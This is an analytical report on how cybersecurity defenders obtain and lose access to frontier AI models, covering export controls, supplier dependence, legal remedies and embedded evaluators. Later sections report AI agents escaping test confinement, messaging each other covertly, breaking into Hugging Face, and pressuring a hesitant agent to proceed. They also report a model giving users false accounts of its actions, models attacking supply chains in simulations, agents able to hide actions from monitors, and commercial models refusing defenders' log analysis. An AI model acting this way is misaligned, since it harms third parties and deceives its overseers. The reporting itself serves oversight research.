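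Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government to overturn the order. Lifting the controls made it less likely that a court would settle the question, since the company had its model back. Representative Sam Liccardo also questioned the new use of export controls in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

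Anthropic complied within hours in June, so legal doubts did not protect defenders. A laboratory may also give in before it receives an order. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the sale.

### Depending on a supplier

A security team that works with one model for months builds a harness around it, learns which of its findings to trust, and may hire fewer people because the model does part of the work. If access ends, the team loses more than the difference in test scores between the old model and its replacement. The new model may need a different harness and make different mistakes, and the team will not be able to quickly hire the specialists it had decided to do without.

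The team may not know which of its tools use the model. A hospital that has never heard of Mythos 5 might buy a scanning product that depends on it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommends that companies find every tool that calls a frontier model, directly or through a supplier. It also warns that switching models may require new checks, because rules on data handling or promises to customers can restrict which models a company can use.

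Having a second supplier helps if one company refuses or withdraws access. ENISA also uses OpenAI's models, and OpenAI cites a November report by ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team, on their review of 27 software projects with models from OpenAI and others. Maintainers assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95% of them. Poland's national response team also used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and MikroTik then fixed them.

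OpenAI and Anthropic are both American. Using both protects a European agency if one company refuses to serve it, but much less if the US government restricts both, as it did with their newest models in June. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. American defenders run less risk from a ban on foreign users, but they also lost Mythos 5 in June and waited two weeks for the first exemptions.

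Dependence may also make defenders reluctant to criticise their supplier. A small security firm that earns its income from penetration testing needs Red Team Access, and Anthropic decides whether it qualifies. The firm might keep quiet about weak safeguards or misleading figures even if nobody threatens it. The known examples are of users who did speak up. Curl's lead developer publicly complained about Anthropic's scanner while his project was using it, and Amazon reported a jailbreak in an Anthropic product despite having invested in the company. But curl could manage without the scanner, and Anthropic needs Amazon at least as much as Amazon needs Mythos, so both were in a much stronger position than a small firm would be.

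Laboratories have commercial reasons not to withdraw access lightly. They earn money from these customers, and a company that cut off a hospital during an attack would find it hard to sell security products afterwards. In June Anthropic apologised to its customers and worked to restore both models. These incentives are weakest when defenders pay little or nothing, or when the laboratory wants to replace a restricted model with a newer one.

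Discretion is also useful for security. If intruders take over a member's account, the laboratory has to cut it off within minutes, before anyone can hold a hearing. A right to uninterrupted access would protect the intruders too. Reddie is concerned more broadly that governments increasingly expect companies to judge who their users are and what they intend. Companies know their systems better than officials do, but their commercial interests can differ from the public's. An emergency power to suspend an account is easier to defend if the company must then give reasons and let someone else review the decision.

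### What could make access a right?

The main proposals would bind different parties, and few would give a defender a right to a model:

| Remedy | What it would make binding | State by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint for cyber defenders | Nothing by itself | Published on 21 October |
| White House accord | Nothing in law; companies promise internal controls and audits | Signed in September |
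| US testing law | Evaluations before release | Bills in Congress, none passed by late November |
| EU AI Act | Access for the European Commission to evaluate models | In force |
| British testing law | Access for UK AISI | UK AISI still relies on voluntary cooperation |
| Guaranteed minimum terms | Notice, reasons and a replacement model for customers | Depends on each contract |
| Publicly owned capacity | Public control over the computers and a copy of the model | Public supercomputers exist, but companies own the strongest models |

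OpenAI describes its October blueprint as a way to give defenders advanced AI while strengthening safeguards and public institutions. The blueprint builds on an April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). Such documents can influence legislation, but they leave OpenAI free to choose its customers. Under the White House accord, auditors might find that a laboratory ignores its own rules, but a hospital that loses access would still have nowhere to appeal.

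Testing laws would mainly help governments. Two days before the June order, Amodei called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law would give laboratories clearer rules, but it could also make it easier to cut off access. The Remote Access Security Act would directly make this easier by confirming the power that Lutnick claimed.

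To protect defenders, a law would have to limit the government as well as the laboratory. It could require officials to give their reasons and to exempt vetted defenders from a suspension unless they contributed to the problem. Lutnick's second letter shows that such an exemption is practical. If he had included it in the first, more than 100 organisations could have kept access to Mythos 5 throughout. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could also publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so that every laboratory knows in advance which models might face controls. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the government's approach as unpredictable and does not consider it a win for security.

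The EU has gone furthest in making access a legal duty. Under its AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model on the EU market to evaluate it, and can fine a developer that refuses. This power does not entitle ENISA or a power company to use the model to fix security flaws, and the law does little about a model that its developer never offers in Europe. A British law giving UK AISI a right of access would also do little about models not offered in Britain. If the US government told a laboratory not to share a model that British law required it to share, the laboratory would have to disobey one of the two governments.

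Minimum contract terms could help sooner, because large customers can ask for them without waiting for new laws. A government that buys access for its hospitals could insist on several months' notice before the supplier retires a model, a fixed price during that period, and an older model to fall back on. It could also bar the supplier from suspending access over criticism of the company. Of these terms, only the right to an older model would have helped on 12 June. No contract would have kept Mythos 5 running that day, because a laboratory cannot promise to ignore its own government's orders.

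Defenders are protected from losing access to a model through a decision by the laboratory or its government only if they run their own copy. Open-weight models already make this possible, and a public body could run one for hospitals and small utilities that lack the equipment. But these models are months behind the best closed ones, and attackers can download them too, so defenders gain no head start. A government could close that gap by developing its own frontier model, but this would cost far more and take years, and that government would then decide who gets access.

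## Internal models and threats from the laboratory itself

Early access gives defenders a better tool than criminals have if they rely on public models. Other opponents may have a model at least as good as the defenders', and sometimes the danger comes from the laboratory that grants the access.

| Threat | How the defender's model compares | Who controls the defender's access |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals with public models | Better, until a comparable model becomes public | The laboratory, under US government influence |
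| A state with its own or a stolen model | About equal at best, if the state stole the newest model | The laboratory and the US government |
| A laboratory that misuses its lead | Older or more restricted | The laboratory that poses the threat |
| AI agents acting against their developer's instructions | Often weaker, possibly the same | The developer that lost control of them |

A state that steals a model's weights can run the model without safeguards, while a defender with early access has the same model, usually with monitoring and some refusals. A state with its own laboratories is harder to compare with defenders, because the lag of four to seven months that UK AISI reports is between published models, and Chinese laboratories may keep stronger ones to themselves, as American laboratories do. An Indian or European agency that worries about American intelligence needs American consent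 to get the model it would defend itself with.

### A laboratory with a lead

A laboratory, or a few people in charge of one, could use an unreleased model to break into competitors' networks or pressure a government. Early access would protect poorly against this hypothetical threat, because the defender would be using a model that the laboratory chose, knows thoroughly and can switch off. The laboratory might also have records of the defender's past requests.

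The lead may also grow because laboratories use their best models to develop the next ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied this at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considers this share very uncertain. If the doubling is right, a partner who gets a model three months late is now as far behind as one who got it six months late before.

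People outside the company could not have seen this acceleration clearly from the public models. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of those models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from one jump at Mythos. The acceleration appears once the scores of unreleased models are added. METR itself warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

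Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. That is a good reason to keep the methods from rivals, but the removal also means that outsiders have to take METR's word for much of what they know about the size of Anthropic's lead.

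### The delay before outsiders get a model

Outside access usually begins when a laboratory prepares a release, and by then its staff and their AI agents may have used the model for some time. The public record gives this sequence for Mythos Preview:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March or earlier | Anthropic's staff have the model, and the first partners start using it |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model |
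| April | UK AISI publishes its first test results |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations join |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, a model of the same class |
| July | Anthropic finishes training another internal model, "Model 2" |

The March date is inferred from Anthropic's statement that partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. The public was therefore about three months or more behind Anthropic's staff.

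The gap soon reopened. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from METR's report, whose training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August report describes a Model 2, probably the first of these three, as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Glasswing members had Mythos 5 at the time.

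The 30-day period in the American executive order comes before a release to trusted partners, so it may never apply to a model that a laboratory keeps for its own research. Outsiders can still test models without waiting for a release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable models at the time, regardless of release plans. METR was looking for signs that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers, and the exercise did not provide security teams with any tools.

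Access that begins only when a laboratory prepares a release also misses the period when some problems first appear. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that OpenAI's staff used on a limited scale. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had not caught, and the company paused access.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

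In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards to measure its hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they got onto the internet, found ways to leave one another messages, and looked in other companies' systems for help with the test. They entered Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and spread to several groups of machines over that weekend.

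Hugging Face detected the intrusion early the following week, through a system that uses AI to sort security alerts. Its staff then tried to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they started with commercial models, which blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, ran it on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the days it would normally have taken.

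GLM-5.2 was probably weaker than the model behind the attack, but it was good enough to read logs. A permissive version of Opus might have done just as well if Hugging Face had already been approved to use it. Applying during the attack would have been too slow, since even the two-day target in Anthropic's October rules is about as long as the agents took to spread.

Willison considers the case the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models harms defenders. Hugging Face was more careful and wrote that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack, which also keeps stolen passwords and attack data from leaving their systems.

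When Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July, it still did not know whose model had attacked it. It considered a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one, but it was neither. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the break-in, and announced its involvement the next day. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

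OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal system. Security staff repaired it and the tests resumed, but the leaders of that response did not know what the messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several of these missed signs. OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by not resuming the tests, though a better model would have helped Hugging Face afterward.

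California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### What outsiders saw of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users false accounts of what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

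Most public information about the model comes from her interview. UK AISI published test results on the same day, but they were for GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how serious the faults were or whether an independent tester would have applied the same standard. They also don't know what OpenAI's staff still use the model for. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that OpenAI will build later GPT-6 versions on the same base model.

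Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but objects that a company made it alone, while users were threatening to switch to Anthropic and competitors were ready to exploit the delay. This model also had a release date, so cancelling it called for some explanation. OpenAI could have kept using a purely internal model with the same faults without telling anyone.

### When the defence and the threat share a model

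If a water company monitors its network with an AI model that never detects a certain kind of intrusion, every other company relying on the same model will miss it too. An attacker with a copy of the model can test attacks on it until one goes undetected. The problem is worse if the model acquired an unwanted aim in training, because the copy guarding the network may share that aim and omit another copy's actions from its reports.

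Adding a second copy of the same monitor does little to catch the attacks that the first one misses. If two monitors each miss one attack in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only one in a hundred, but two copies that fail on the same attacks still miss one in ten.

In July some of OpenAI's agents influenced one another in this way. One of them reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that the agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model behind Daybreak Blue at the time, joined in and copied private test data from Hugging Face. This is a reason to doubt that an older model from the same laboratory is an independent check on a newer one.

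A related worry is that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI also offers to defenders, may itself carry out attacks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in UK AISI's simulations Astra attacked the software supply chain without authorisation in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so the rate in real use may be much lower. Defenders who give such a model access to their network still have to guard against attacks by the model, in addition to those by intruders.

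A defender can reduce this risk by using a model from a rival laboratory, as Hugging Face ended up doing for other reasons. Different training makes identical faults less likely but doesn't rule them out, because laboratories use similar methods. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Claude models, too, have escaped sealed tests and got into outside organisations' systems. If one company trained its model on the answers of another company's model, as the White House accuses Moonshot AI of doing, the new model may have acquired some of the other's faults as well as its skills.

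OpenAI's monitoring has become faster. In July the decisive alert came eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face. On 20 September, when an agent in a closed training run reached a public chatbot, the alert came after 15 minutes, though OpenAI needed about two and a half hours more to stop the run. Monitoring is more reliable if agents cannot interfere with it, but METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, reviewed OpenAI's system in July and August and found that agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from it (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not verified the fixes.

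Other protections don't involve AI. A revoked password is useless to a criminal, a spy or an agent, whichever model they use. Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, none of which required a laboratory's permission. But ordinary protections can also fail. OpenAI had cut off its agents' direct internet access, but they got out through flaws in a shared internal service.

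### Evaluators inside the laboratories

After the intrusion, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood for an independent analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The first message from one agent to others dates from 12 May. An evaluator who works inside the laboratory all year could trace such activity back to its first messages. On 12 September Dario Amodei promised to let outsiders work this way at Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

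Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, was awkward because Anthropic pays for the work and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess.

The arrangement with six METR staff that Anthropic announced on 15 October comes closer to the promise. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, although they give it access and let it use their models for free (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). OpenAI followed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

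| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Internal systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can use | Selected models, data and monitoring records, without the staff's Slack messages |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Limited; at Apollo, mainly with people OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can remove only narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can remove confidential information; some results stay internal |

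Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes Anthropic's terms. METR's team does not see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the design of the models. It can say so publicly if it thinks Anthropic has cut too much from a report. Less trusted evaluators have more restrictive terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, needs permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

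Six independent researchers may be too few to assess the risks of Anthropic's AI. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with what the company produces, and to leave some of it unread. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but Krell says banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of practice.

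OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Apollo has six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether anyone would notice. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests and cannot publish results about internal-only models. Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi welcomes all four projects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but observes that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

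Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired see the programme as a retreat. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

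The rules on conversations matter because a team of OpenAI employees first noticed the agents' messages in May. If an Apollo assessor heard something similar from an employee today, Apollo could publish it only after confirming it independently or getting a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI declined to give one, Apollo could report the refusal.
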